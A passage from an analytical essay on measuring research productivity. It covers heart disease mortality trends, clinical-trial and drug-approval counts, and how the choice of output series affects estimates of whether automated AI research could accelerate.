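The share of people taking blood pressure drugs rose from 6.0% to 18.3% between 1980 and 2000, and the share taking cholesterol drugs rose from zero to 7.7%. Guo and colleagues estimated what readings would have been in 2000 if treatment had stayed at its 1980 level. They added 18.8 points to the blood pressure of some treated people and 1.09 millimoles per litre to the LDL ("bad") cholesterol of all treated people.

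This correction lowers the estimate of deaths prevented by changes in risk factors outside medicine from 150,000 to about 81,000. The estimate for treatments stays at 159,330, so Guo and colleagues attribute 66% of the decline to treatments and 34% to changes in risk factors.

The 66% isn't directly comparable with the original 47%, because it is a share of the deaths that the model explains, not of the whole fall. On the same basis, the original study gives treatments 52%. The correction also leaves more of the fall unexplained. Treatments and risk factors now account for about 240,000 of the 341,745 averted deaths, so the unexplained part grows from 10% to 30%. (The abstract gives a total of 236,728, but its two parts add up to 240,422.)

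The correction is probably in the right direction, but its size is uncertain. Guo and colleagues report that their results were sensitive to how much they added back to the readings of treated people. Their work shows that treatment may have contributed more than half of the explained gain, but it doesn't show that treatment saved more lives than Ford and colleagues estimated.

### Public health as a confounder

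Jones and Greene (2012), in *The Contributions Of Prevention And Treatment To The Decline In Cardiovascular Mortality*, draw lessons from forty years of debate over the two. Measuring research productivity instead requires distinguishing between gains that came from research and gains that didn't, and prevention produced both kinds.

The early studies linking smoking to lung cancer also helped prevent heart disease. Much of the evidence on blood pressure and cholesterol came from the Framingham Heart Study, which began following residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948. As with cancer, dividing the lives saved in a year by the number of papers published that year therefore credits later researchers with older work, and here some of that work came from other fields. PubMed also classifies high blood pressure as a disease of the blood vessels, so many papers on it don't have the "Heart Diseases"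 heading that Bloom and colleagues counted.

Tobacco taxes, eating habits and access to care determine how many people benefit from research, but they aren't research themselves. How widely hospitals use a treatment matters too. If hospitals had given aspirin to all the men in the earlier example instead of 84%, they would have prevented about 830 deaths instead of 696, without any new research.

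Between 1980 and 2000, the effects of changes in habits and weight nearly cancelled out. Less smoking and more exercise prevented about 57,000 deaths in 2000, while higher body weight and more diabetes added about 59,000. But Americans had been giving up cigarettes since the 1960s, whereas obesity began to rise quickly only in the mid-1980s. The combined effect of these changes therefore probably added to measured progress at the start of the Bloom series and reduced it towards the end.

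A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that changes in habits and weight contributed one percentage point of the 2.7% yearly fall in the death rate in the 1970s, but slowed the fall by one point in the 2000s, when the rate fell by 3.3% a year. The yearly fall due to everything else would then have risen from 1.7% to 4.3%, a factor of 2.5. Research productivity would have fallen about 2-fold instead of 4-fold if research is measured by publications, which rose 5.1-fold, and about 10-fold instead of 20-fold if it is measured by trials.

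Studies of different periods give some idea of how much the treatment share actually changed. According to Ford and colleagues, an earlier study credited treatments with 40% of the US decline in heart disease mortality in 1968–1976, or 43% of the part it explained. If the share rose from 43% to the 52% estimated for 1980–2000, the correction used for corn would reduce the 5.3-fold fall in productivity to 4.4-fold. Using the 66% from Guo and colleagues instead would reduce it to 3.4-fold. These figures are rough because the studies' methods differ, but the treatment share would have had to rise more than fivefold to explain the whole fall in productivity.

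### The slowdown after 2010

The Bloom series ends in 2011, just as progress against heart disease stalled. At ages 55–64, the death rate was 186.6 per 100,000 in 2010 and 189.6 in 2016. *Cancer and Heart Disease Death Rates Among Men and Women* (Curtin, 2020) reports that the rate for men aged 45–64 fell from 235.7 in 1999 to 183.5 in 2011, then rose to 192.9 in 2018. The rate for women in this age group also rose after 2011.

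Extending the series to 2016 with the same age group would make both idea output and research productivity negative. At ages 75–84, however, the death rate kept falling between 2010 and 2016, by 2.0% a year, about half as fast as in the previous decade. The choice of age group made little difference before 2010, but after that it determines whether the data show slower progress or a reversal.

Across all ages, the age-adjusted death rate from heart disease fell by 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2011 and by 0.7% a year from 2011 to 2019, according to official figures reported by HealthDay. Even if research effort had stopped growing, research productivity would have dropped by a factor of 5.3 between the two periods, as measured by the percentage fall in death rates. That is as large as the decline from 1968 to 2011 in the publication-based measure.

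*US life expectancy stalls due to cardiovascular disease, not drug deaths* (Mehta, Abrams and Myrskylä, 2020) estimates that if death rates from cardiovascular disease, which includes strokes, had kept falling at their 2000–2009 pace, life expectancy at age 25 would have been 1.14 years higher by 2017 for both men and women. Preventing the rise in drug deaths after 2010 would have added only 0.36 years for men and 0.14 for women. A loss of 1.14 years over seven years is about 160 years of life per 1,000 people annually, roughly equal to the entire output that Bloom and colleagues had measured for heart disease.

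Other countries were still reducing heart disease deaths, so Mehta and colleagues reject the idea that the sudden drop happened because medicine had run out of ways to do so. In 2010, the US cardiovascular death rate was close to the average of ten countries with high life expectancy, but by 2016 it was 30% above that average. Japan's rates were already very low and continued to fall. *US exceptionalism?* found that by 2019 the US rate at ages 55–64 was higher than in every peer country it examined.

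This comparison is strong evidence of a confounder. Doctors in Japan and France can read the same journals as doctors in the United States, so a worldwide shortage of new ideas should have affected all of these countries. Such a shortage may still explain part of the slowdown, since Acosta, Mehta and colleagues (2022) note in *Cardiovascular Mortality Gap* that progress has also stalled recently in other countries with high life expectancy, though later and less severely.

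Mehta and colleagues consider obesity a likely cause, because it rose earlier in the United States than in other rich countries. The country may also already have received most of the benefit from its early decline in smoking. They think treatment failures are a less likely cause, since average cholesterol didn't worsen and blood pressure stayed fairly stable. If so, treatment research may have continued to save lives while worsening health hid the gains.

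The total for heart disease also combines opposite trends. *Heart Disease Mortality in the United States 1970 to 2022* (King and colleagues, 2025) examined coronary disease separately from other heart conditions. Deaths from coronary disease fell by 81% over the period, while deaths from conditions such as heart failure and irregular heartbeat rose by 81%, according to Public Health Post's *The Heart’s Changing Beat*. PhillyVoice's *Fewer Americans are dying of heart attacks* (2025) reports that heart disease deaths overall fell by 66%. These figures imply yearly falls of about 3.1% for coronary disease and 2.1% for all heart disease, so research on heart attacks looks considerably more productive when measured on its own.

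The pandemic makes the latest figures hard to interpret. Mehta, Polizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The US life expectancy rebound*, found that the age-adjusted heart disease death rate rose from 161.4 per 100,000 in 2019 to 173.6 in 2021, then fell to 157.5 in 2024. The rate fell by only 0.5% a year from 2019 to 2024. From 2021 to 2024 it fell by 3.2% a year, close to its pace before the stall, which would suggest that research productivity had recovered. But much of that decline only reversed the pandemic increase, so the longer comparison is better.

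Provisional figures for 2025 don't show whether progress has resumed. Ahmad and colleagues count 694,708 heart disease deaths, 1.6% more than in 2024, but they give no death rate for the disease, and an ageing population can have more deaths even when the risk at each age is falling. The death rate from all causes fell by 4.6%, which is encouraging, but part of the fall may come from revised population estimates. The published deaths and rates imply that the number of Americans aged 85 and over grew by 9% in one year, which is too fast to be due to ageing alone. At ages 55–64, where the estimated population hardly changed, the death rate from all causes fell by 1.9%.

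## Clinical trials and new drugs: counting medical research

Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller used language models to search the medical literature and found that researchers have published a roughly constant number of drug trials each year since 2010, while the number of papers that cite those trials has nearly doubled. Their result casts doubt on the cancer and heart disease cases, where Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by counting papers. If papers have become easier to produce, the counts overstate the growth of research and therefore the fall in its productivity.

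Bloom and colleagues also examined new drugs, where they could measure research input by spending instead of by counting papers. Spending is a better measure of input, but their measure of output, the number of drugs that regulators approve, is a poor measure of medical progress.

### Why papers stand in for spending

Research budgets rarely list spending by disease. A laboratory that studies cell division may contribute to the treatment of a dozen cancers, and a drug company reports one research budget for all its products. PubMed's subject headings, by contrast, sort papers from many decades by disease.

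Economists more often treat papers as a product of research than as a measure of effort. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they reverse the usual practice. The two are related by

papers = research effort × papers per unit of effort

Counting papers works as a measure of research effort only if the effort per paper stays constant. If researchers learn to write twice as many papers with the same effort, the count doubles and measured research productivity halves, even though medical progress has not changed.

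Durvasula and colleagues argue that clinical trials are a better measure because their number is hard to increase. A trial needs hospitals that can run it, patients who meet its criteria, and money to monitor them for six months to twenty years. Trials also account for much of the cost of a new drug. PhRMA (2022), the US drug industry's trade association, reports that its members spent 49% of their 2021 research budgets on the three phases of testing before approval and another 13% on trials of drugs already on the market. They attributed only 15% to work before human testing, though they left 18% unclassified.

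### Finding the trials

Public registries give an unreliable count of trials because companies and universities often register their trials late or not at all. The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim added 804 studies to the US registry in 2014, but only 72 of them had started that year. In a set of about 600 trials of psychiatric drugs, the share in the registry rose from roughly 40% in 2010 to 80% in 2019, so a count of registered trials could double even if the number of trials run stayed the same.

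Durvasula and colleagues instead searched for published papers reporting the results of studies that gave people a drug and followed what happened. This excludes animal experiments, reviews and new analyses of old data, but also trials of surgery, exercise and other non-drug treatments.

They began with 1.8 million papers from 2010–2022 that had a trial-like label, a registry number or a phrase such as "control group" in the abstract. They classified about 3,000 abstracts by hand, and only 11% qualified. OpenAI's GPT-4 could also classify abstracts well, but running it on all of them would have cost around $130,000. They therefore paid about $4,500 for GPT-4 to label 64,000 abstracts, then used those labels to train much smaller open models. These matched GPT-4's accuracy, and they used four of them together to classify the full set.

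The combined model made 27 mistakes on 993 hand-labelled abstracts set aside for testing, an error rate of 2.7%. About half of the mistakes were on abstracts that are hard even for a person to classify. Still, the low error rate makes the model look better than it is, because so few abstracts qualify that a program rejecting all of them would be right about nine times in ten. A more useful measure is the share of accepted papers that are drug trials, which is 82%. A widely used tool from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, misses almost no trials, but only 8% of the papers it accepts are trials.

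The model accepted about 8% of the full set. If it accepted the same share of the test abstracts, its 27 mistakes were about 15 papers wrongly included and 12 trials missed, with the missed trials making up roughly one in seven of all trials in the test. Neither error is likely to hide a large increase in trials. The wrongly included papers came from a growing pool, so they would push the count up. Missed trials would distort the trend only if the share missed changed over time.

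### More papers, but not more trials

The final census contains 152,027 papers, an average of about 11,700 a year. The annual number changed little, and was 10,903 in 2010. American researchers led about 30% of the trials throughout, and the shares with US public funding and with citations in leading medical journals also stayed level.

For comparison, Durvasula and colleagues collected papers that cite recent trials but don't report new ones. Authors in China published about 225% more of these papers in 2019 than in 2013, while American authors published only slightly more.

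Many of the additional papers summarize existing research. The size of the increase in reviews between 2013 and 2019 depends on how one identifies them:

| Method | 2013 | 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 100 papers from each year | – | – | about 30% |
| PubMed's labels for reviews | 9,407 | 14,991 | 59% |
| Strict keyword search | 1,606 | 3,372 | 110% |

Doctors need good reviews, but reviewing twenty trials takes far less work than running them, and a count of publications gives the review the same weight as any one of the trials.

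The average paper also seems to have become less important. The citing papers' senior authors went from a median of three papers per year to five, while their median number of citations from leading journals fell from three to one. Citations are an imperfect guide to quality, but one would expect this pattern if scientists were dividing similar amounts of work among more papers.

### A label that changed its meaning

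The narrower count that Bloom and colleagues used depends on the labels that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to papers in PubMed. Durvasula and colleagues found the "Clinical Trial" label unreliable. It appears on 79,029 papers from 2010 to 2022, and 13,969 of them (18%) are in their census. Those 13,969 papers make up 9% of the census.

The 18% exaggerates the problem for the heart disease and cancer cases. A trial comparing two operations is a real trial and relevant research, but the census leaves it out because it doesn't test a drug. Still, the label also covers papers that only discuss trials. These are easy to confuse with actual trials in PubMed, where "clinical trial" is a publication type and "clinical trials" is a subject heading, as the National Library of Medicine explains.

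Indexers also changed how they used the label. It appears on 19,937 papers from 2005 but only 7,518 from 2006, apparently because they switched to more specific labels such as "Randomized Controlled Trial". The National Library of Medicine has confirmed on the NNLM website that it changed its indexing of randomized trials from 2005. It also arranged its labels in a hierarchy for 2006. According to the library, a search for "clinical trial" now also returns papers with the narrower labels, unless the user turns this feature off. Two economists could therefore search for the same label and get very different trends.

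In 2010–2022 the exact label appears on about 6,100 papers a year, less than a third of the 2005 figure. Counting only those papers would make research effort appear to fall sharply and productivity appear to rise sharply, so the 2006 break doesn't explain why productivity appeared to fall. A rising count must come from a broader search than one for the exact label. The break is good evidence that the label is an unstable measure, but not that it always exaggerates the growth of research.

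Earlier changes could have affected the period that Bloom and colleagues studied. *Methodological developments in searching for studies for systematic reviews* describes a project, agreed in 1993, that found more than 125,000 trial reports without the proper label and labeled them. According to the National Library of Medicine, volunteers sent it further corrections every year until 2005 and irregularly after that. Correcting old papers raises the early counts and so reduces measured growth. If the volunteers found recent trials more easily than old ones, the corrections would instead increase measured growth.

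We can put a rough limit on the error by assuming that better labelling explains the whole gap between the growth of trials and the growth of publications. Research productivity would then have fallen only as much as the publication count implies, which is 1.2-fold instead of 4.8-fold for cancer and 5.3-fold instead of 25-fold for heart disease.

### How far the criticism reaches

The census starts in 2010, so it barely overlaps with the series it calls into question, which end in 2006 for cancer and 2011 for heart disease. Durvasula and colleagues chose that year because most medical journals had by then adopted a standard format for reporting trials. Before that, a change in the number of papers might reflect new reporting rules rather than new research. The researchers say their findings cannot be used to judge earlier trends.

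The evidence therefore weakens the method more than it overturns the earlier result. To see how much it could matter, suppose that some of the papers in the final year represent no additional research effort compared with the first year. The share needed to make research productivity constant is

1 − (1 ÷ measured fall in research productivity)

| Case, counting all publications | Measured fall | Share of final-year papers that would have to represent no effort |
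|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1.2-fold | 17% |
| Heart disease | 5.3-fold | 81% |
| Breast cancer | 8.2-fold | 88% |

For all cancers, 17% is easy to believe, because about 30% of the papers citing trials in 2013 were reviews, and a moderate rise in their share since 1975 would be enough. The figures for heart disease and breast cancer are much harder to accept. Easier publishing could have exaggerated the decline in research productivity for these two diseases, but it would have to account for more than four-fifths of all papers to explain the whole decline.

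### What a trial costs

A flat number of trials doesn't mean that research effort was flat. A study of 30 patients counts as one trial, and so does a study of 30,000. The quantity that matters is

research effort = number of trials × effort per trial

Trials have become more laborious. Berndt and Cockburn found in *Price Indexes for Clinical Trial Research* that payments to the doctors and hospitals running trials rose 4.5-fold per patient between 1989 and 2011. An official price index for biomedical research inputs rose only 2.2-fold. Most of the gap seems to come from changes in the trials themselves, as each site enrolled fewer patients and did more than twice as much work. Relative to input prices, payments per patient roughly doubled, growing about 3.3% a year. If that growth continued from 2010 to 2022, research effort would have grown by almost half even with the same number of trials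 and patients.

Durvasula and colleagues think rising costs are unlikely to change their conclusion. They cite *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that costs were roughly stable from 2000 to 2018. That study estimates the average cost of a new drug at $879 million in 2018 prices, including failed projects and the cost of capital.

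However, the cost per drug can stay level while each trial becomes more expensive, if more candidates succeed and companies need fewer trials for each approval. Sertkaya and colleagues also found that companies raised research spending from 11.9% of sales in 2008 to 17.7% in 2019.

Other estimates disagree about both the level and the trend. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) reviewed estimates from $944 million to $2.8 billion per drug and concluded that costs had risen over time. Much of the range comes from the choice of companies. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* describes an estimate that averages $1.3 billion and uses public accounts, which had enough detail for only 63 of 355 drugs, mostly from small and medium-sized firms. Another estimate, of about $2.8 billion, uses confidential data from ten large companies. Because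 the samples differ so much, comparing an old estimate with a new one gives little evidence about the trend.

PhRMA members spent $50.7 billion on research in 2010 and $102.3 billion in 2021. If skilled wages rose by 3% a year, the effective number of researchers grew by nearly half. The comparison with the trial count is loose, since the census covers trials worldwide, including those run by universities. But the growth in spending makes it doubtful that the drug industry's research effort was as flat as its trial count.

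### New drugs per unit of spending

Worries about the cost of new drugs are older than the Bloom paper. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law.

Bloom and colleagues obtained a similar result with their own method. They measured output as the number of new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market) that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves in a year. They measured research effort as the spending of PhRMA members divided by the wage of skilled workers. Between 1970 and 2014, effort rose about 9-fold. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, or about 6.5% a year, halving every eleven years. It then partly recovered, so the fall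 over the whole period was 5-fold.

Approvals in 2014 were thus about 1.8 times their 1970 level, but it took nine times the effort to get them.

The recovery after 2007 came almost entirely from more approvals, since PhRMA members' spending rose by only 11% between 2007 and 2014, before adjusting for wages. Using data on more than 50,000 drug projects from 1990 to 2017, *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) also reports a recent increase in the industry's productivity.

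Spending data avoid the problems of counting papers, but they need a suitable price adjustment. In *Is the Pharmaceutical Industry in a Productivity Crisis?*, Cockburn argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the decline in productivity by ignoring the rising prices of research inputs. Dividing spending by the skilled wage answers much of this objection. The adjusted figures still include the additional work that each trial now involves, as they should, because that work is part of the effort needed to get a drug approved.

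Another weakness is that the spending series covers only PhRMA's members and omits some of their research abroad. PhRMA put spending by the whole US industry in 2018 at more than $102 billion, according to IPWatchdog, compared with $79.6 billion for its members. PhRMA also adopted new membership rules in 2017, so the group of companies has changed. The IQVIA Institute, a research group owned by a health data company, describes smaller, newer companies as increasingly important in drug development. If their drugs are counted as output but their spending is left out of the input, part of the measured recovery in productivity is not real.

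### What counts as one drug

The number of approvals is a poor measure of research output because every drug counts the same. According to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency approved 46 novel drugs in 2025. They include the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a life-threatening disease that affects the heart and muscles, and Keytruda Qlex, which combines an established cancer drug with an enzyme so that it can be injected under the skin.

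Only 20 of the 46 work in a way that no existing drug does. Half are for rare diseases, which the United States defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people. Such a drug may transform its patients' lives while adding almost nothing to national life expectancy. If companies have moved from common diseases to rare ones, the number of approvals could hold steady while the years of life saved fall.

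The count of novel drugs also leaves out some progress. It doesn't change when researchers discover that an old drug works against another disease. The 2025 total of 46 excludes products such as vaccines and gene therapies that a separate FDA center handles. Adding that center's approvals brings the total to 58.

Finally, approvals depend on the regulator. They reached a record in 1996, but scientists hadn't become unusually productive that year. *The promises of quantitative systems pharmacology modelling for drug development* points out that the FDA may have been clearing a backlog after a rule change. The FDA approved 22 novel drugs in 2016 and 59 in 2018, so ending the series in 2016 instead of 2018 would more than halve the final figure for research productivity.

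Bloom and colleagues raise some of these objections themselves. They would prefer to know how important each drug is, which is partly why they measured years of life saved from particular diseases.

### Approvals and spending since 2007

The FDA has approved about 47 novel drugs a year since 2016. Its average since 2007 is 38, which implies about 29 a year from 2007 to 2015. Dividing these figures by PhRMA members' spending shows whether the recovery lasted. Because a drug often takes around a decade to develop, the last column uses spending from ten years earlier. Spending is in current dollars.

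| Years of approval | Approvals per year | Approvals per $1 billion spent in the same years | Approvals per $1 billion spent ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2015 | about 29 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| 2016–2018 | 42 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 2019–2021 | 50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 2022–2025 | 47 | – | 0.9 |

Approvals per dollar have hardly changed by either measure. Because skilled wages rose each year, a dollar paid for less research labor, so approvals per effective researcher probably rose somewhat. If wages grew 3% a year, the last column implies an increase of about a quarter between the first and last periods. So the long decline stopped, at least if each approval counts as one unit of progress.

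It may resume, because spending has since grown much faster than approvals. Large drug companies spent $190 billion on research in 2024, 73% more than five years earlier, according to the IQVIA Institute (2025). The FDA approved 48 drugs in 2019 and 50 in 2024. If skilled wages rose by 4% a year, each year's approvals divided by that year's effective researchers fell by about a quarter over the period. Growth in spending has now paused. BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape* reports that the 16 largest companies spent $159.1 billion in 2025, down from $165 billion in 2024.

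Most of the drugs this money paid for have yet to reach the FDA. If approvals lag research by ten years and wages grow 3% a year, the research PhRMA members funded in 2021 would have to produce about 70 approvals in 2031 to match the productivity of 2022–2025. The FDA's highest annual total in the past ten years is 59.

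## Choosing an output series for AI research

If AI systems take over AI research, they could produce better systems, which could then do more research. Forecasts of whether this loop would speed up or die out depend largely on the returns parameter r. Forecasters estimate r with the same kind of equation that Bloom and colleagues applied to corn and computer chips. They therefore also have to choose an output series, and that choice matters far more for AI than it did for crops.

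### When research speeds itself up

The general form of the equation is

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

and r is λ ÷ β. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, applies it to a future in which AI does all the research, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Here A is the efficiency of the software, and doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S is then proportional to A. Replacing S with c × A, where c is a constant, gives

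growth rate of A = α × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as A rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With an r of 2, β is 0.5, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The second doubling takes eight and a half months, the third takes six, and infinitely many fit into 3.4 years. That can't happen, so the model must break down, but a lot of progress could come first. With an r of 0.5, β is 2 and the doublings take one year, two years, four years and so on.

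### Why r depends on the unit

Suppose a second forecaster records progress as B, which is A raised to some positive power k. Whenever A grows by 1%, B grows by about k%, so

growth rate of B = k × α × B^(−β/k) × S^λ

The research history is the same, but β becomes β ÷ k and r becomes k × r. For example, counting transistors along the edge of a chip instead of over its whole surface makes k one half, so r for chips falls from 5 to 2.5.

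A forecast shouldn't depend on how anyone records progress. It won't, as long as the forecaster also restates the link from output back to research effort. If effort is proportional to A, it is proportional to B^(1/k), and substituting this gives

growth rate of B = constant × B^((λ − β)/k)

The exponent is positive in exactly the same cases as before. The second forecaster's r has to exceed k, not 1, for progress to accelerate. More generally, if a 1% rise in the output series raises research effort by m%, progress accelerates when

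m × r > 1

Changing the unit multiplies r by k and divides m by k, so their product stays the same. A forecaster who compares r with 1 assumes that m is 1, and should therefore use an output series for which there is some reason to believe that assumption.

Higher corn yields don't create more plant breeders in any fixed proportion, and longer lives don't create more cancer researchers. Corn's β of 3 to 7 measures how much harder it became to raise yields by another 1%, not how much harder it will become to make AI software 1% more efficient. Using it for AI would mean treating a 1% gain in yield and a 1% gain in software efficiency as equally large steps. Life expectancy is an even worse guide, since the same medical progress gave a β of 2 when measured by death rates and 16 when measured by years of life.

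AI also changes much faster than crops. Corn yields rose less than twofold between 1969 and 2009, so choosing between percentages and bushels changed the measured fall in research productivity by a factor of about two. If software efficiency triples every year, it is 3^5 = 243 times higher after five years. Its yearly percentage growth is unchanged, but its yearly absolute gain is 243 times larger. If research effort rose tenfold over those years, research productivity fell tenfold measured by percentage growth and rose 24-fold measured by absolute gains. In this example β is about 0.4, low enough for the choice of unit to reverse the result, as with chips.

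### Early estimates for chess and other software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made an early attempt to estimate r for software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed change and estimate how much it adds to the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.

Elo ratings don't suit the growth equation because their zero point is arbitrary, which makes percentage growth in a rating meaningless. Erdil and his co-authors used the known relationship between computing time and playing strength to convert each Elo gain into an equivalent saving in computation. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran.

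| Domain | Output series | Research effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computation for a given strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | Running time | Publishing authors | Median above 1 |
| Linear programming | Running time | Publishing authors | Median above 1 |
| Computer vision | Computation for training | Publishing authors | Median above 1 |
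| Reinforcement learning | Examples needed for training | Publishing authors | Median above 1 |
| US economy | TFP | As in Bloom and colleagues | 0.25 |

The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1. The four medians above 1 are not statistically distinguishable from 1 either. For those domains, Erdil and his co-authors had only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years, so each estimate combines a single data point with prior assumptions about plausible values. They couldn't check whether the equation fitted the path of progress or whether progress had sped up.

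The estimates for software are still much higher than the one for the US economy, which is a reason to take the possibility of acceleration seriously. But the software estimates measure different kinds of output. Epoch AI notes that the threshold of 1 doesn't strictly apply to computer vision or reinforcement learning, because reducing the compute needed to train a model is not the same as reducing the compute needed to run it. The threshold doesn't strictly apply to chess either, because a faster Stockfish can't be used to improve Stockfish. Its r is informative about AI only if AI software gets harder to improve at a similar rate.

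The data on research effort are weaker still. A count of authors in one field leaves out ideas from neighboring fields. Language models, for instance, rely on residual connections, which researchers developed for image recognition. Counting only a company's own staff and computers leaves out university research. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the research in the count, the estimate of effort growth is too high and the estimate of r is too low. Corn posed the same choice between narrow and broad measures of seed research, and *Estimating Idea Production* warns that a narrow measure can grow much faster because it starts from a lower base.

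The paper also reports that, in practice, there may be no available measure of research effort that improves the equation's fit over a version in which λ is zero and effort has no effect. Research surely has an effect, but if the data don't reveal that effect, they can't reliably show whether r is 0.8 or 1.2.

### Software efficiency, added compute and better data

Among the candidate series, software efficiency has the clearest link to research effort, if it measures the computation needed to run a system of fixed ability. If a company halves that computation, its chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and m is 1.

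Even then, m is 1 only if research needs nothing but researchers. AI researchers also need chips for experiments. Suppose that

research effort = (number of AI researchers)^(1/3) × (computation for experiments)^(2/3)

With a fixed supply of computation for experiments, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 26%. This makes m one third, so r has to exceed 3 before progress accelerates. None of the central estimates is secure enough to establish that r is that high. If better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, m is between one third and 1.

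A measure of efficiency at a fixed level of ability also doesn't capture improvements in ability. A million copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could not do the work of one competent researcher. A new model that could do this work would be a very large advance, but it would not show up in a series based on the cost of running GPT-2.

Added computing power (compute) confounds measures of training efficiency, as weather did for corn yields. It improves the models without any new idea, and it can make ideas look better than they were. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which each input passes through only part of the network. In his made-up figures, the design raises efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute.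 A company that discovers the design, scales up its training runs and then measures the benefit will credit the algorithm with part of the gain that came from added compute.

The forecasts concern a period in which AI software improves while the supply of chips hardly changes, so Davidson suggests measuring efficiency gains with the amount of compute held fixed. Suppose a company trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 calculations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25, and that matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26. The usual method divides 10^26 by 3 × 10^25, which gives a 3.3-fold gain. Under the corrected method, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only the 2025 amount of compute. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 calculations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

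When output and effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort. The correction lowers the continuously compounded growth rate of efficiency from 120% to 92%, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson thinks the real bias is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. His guess about how companies calculate these figures is reasonable, but they don't publish them, and he asks them to release the data.

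Compute is easier to hold constant than weather. Agronomists can only simulate how modern corn would have grown in the weather of 1969, but an AI company can train its new algorithms with last year's amount of compute and see what happens. Unlike farmers with the weather, however, companies choose how much compute to buy, and successful research helps to pay for it.

Better training data are harder to classify. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports results from training small models on every combination of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, and data account for roughly two-thirds of its growth rate. Leaving data out of the output series would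 then cut an estimate of r by about two-thirds.

Credit for corn yields was hard to divide between seed and planting density, largely because each worked better with the other. Patel and Han found little such interaction between data and model design. The sum of the two effects explains 88% of the variation in their models' scores, so credit can be divided less arbitrarily than it was for corn.

Whether data belong in the output series is still debatable. Working out which web pages make a model better is research, and automated researchers could probably do a lot of it. Collecting more pages is closer to adding an input, like buying more fertilizer. The result also may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han argue that large models can use poor text that would waste a small model's limited capacity, and that new designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible.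 An experiment with small runs can't measure that benefit.

### Pretraining loss

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving problems or writing code and receives rewards for success. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it wasn't trained on after pretraining, so lower is better.

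In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since 2022. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure and set common safety standards based on it. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

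Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to pretraining losses. The fitted loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If research effort had stayed level, research productivity would have risen sevenfold, whereas it declined in almost every crop and disease calculation.

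Delayed release could explain much of the jump. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model that arrived around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated ideas and then used compute it had been unable to use before.

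A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The first line falls by 0.04 over the two years before February 2026, and the second falls by about 0.12 from then to November 2026. If the whole 0.16 were spread evenly over those two years and nine months, the decline would be 0.06 a year, which is 2.7 times the old pace instead of seven times. Part of the acceleration would remain, and some of that would be due to the unused compute.

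The lag between research spending and its benefits is much shorter in AI than in farming, where the benefits peak 12 to 20 years after the spending. An AI company's own researchers can also use a model months before the public does, whereas a new wheat variety doesn't raise yields until farmers plant it. For a forecast of AI research speeding itself up, the useful date is when a model starts helping inside the company. Release dates are later than this, by an amount that may vary from model to model.

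Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of his comparisons between loss and Anthropic's index of overall capability:

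| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

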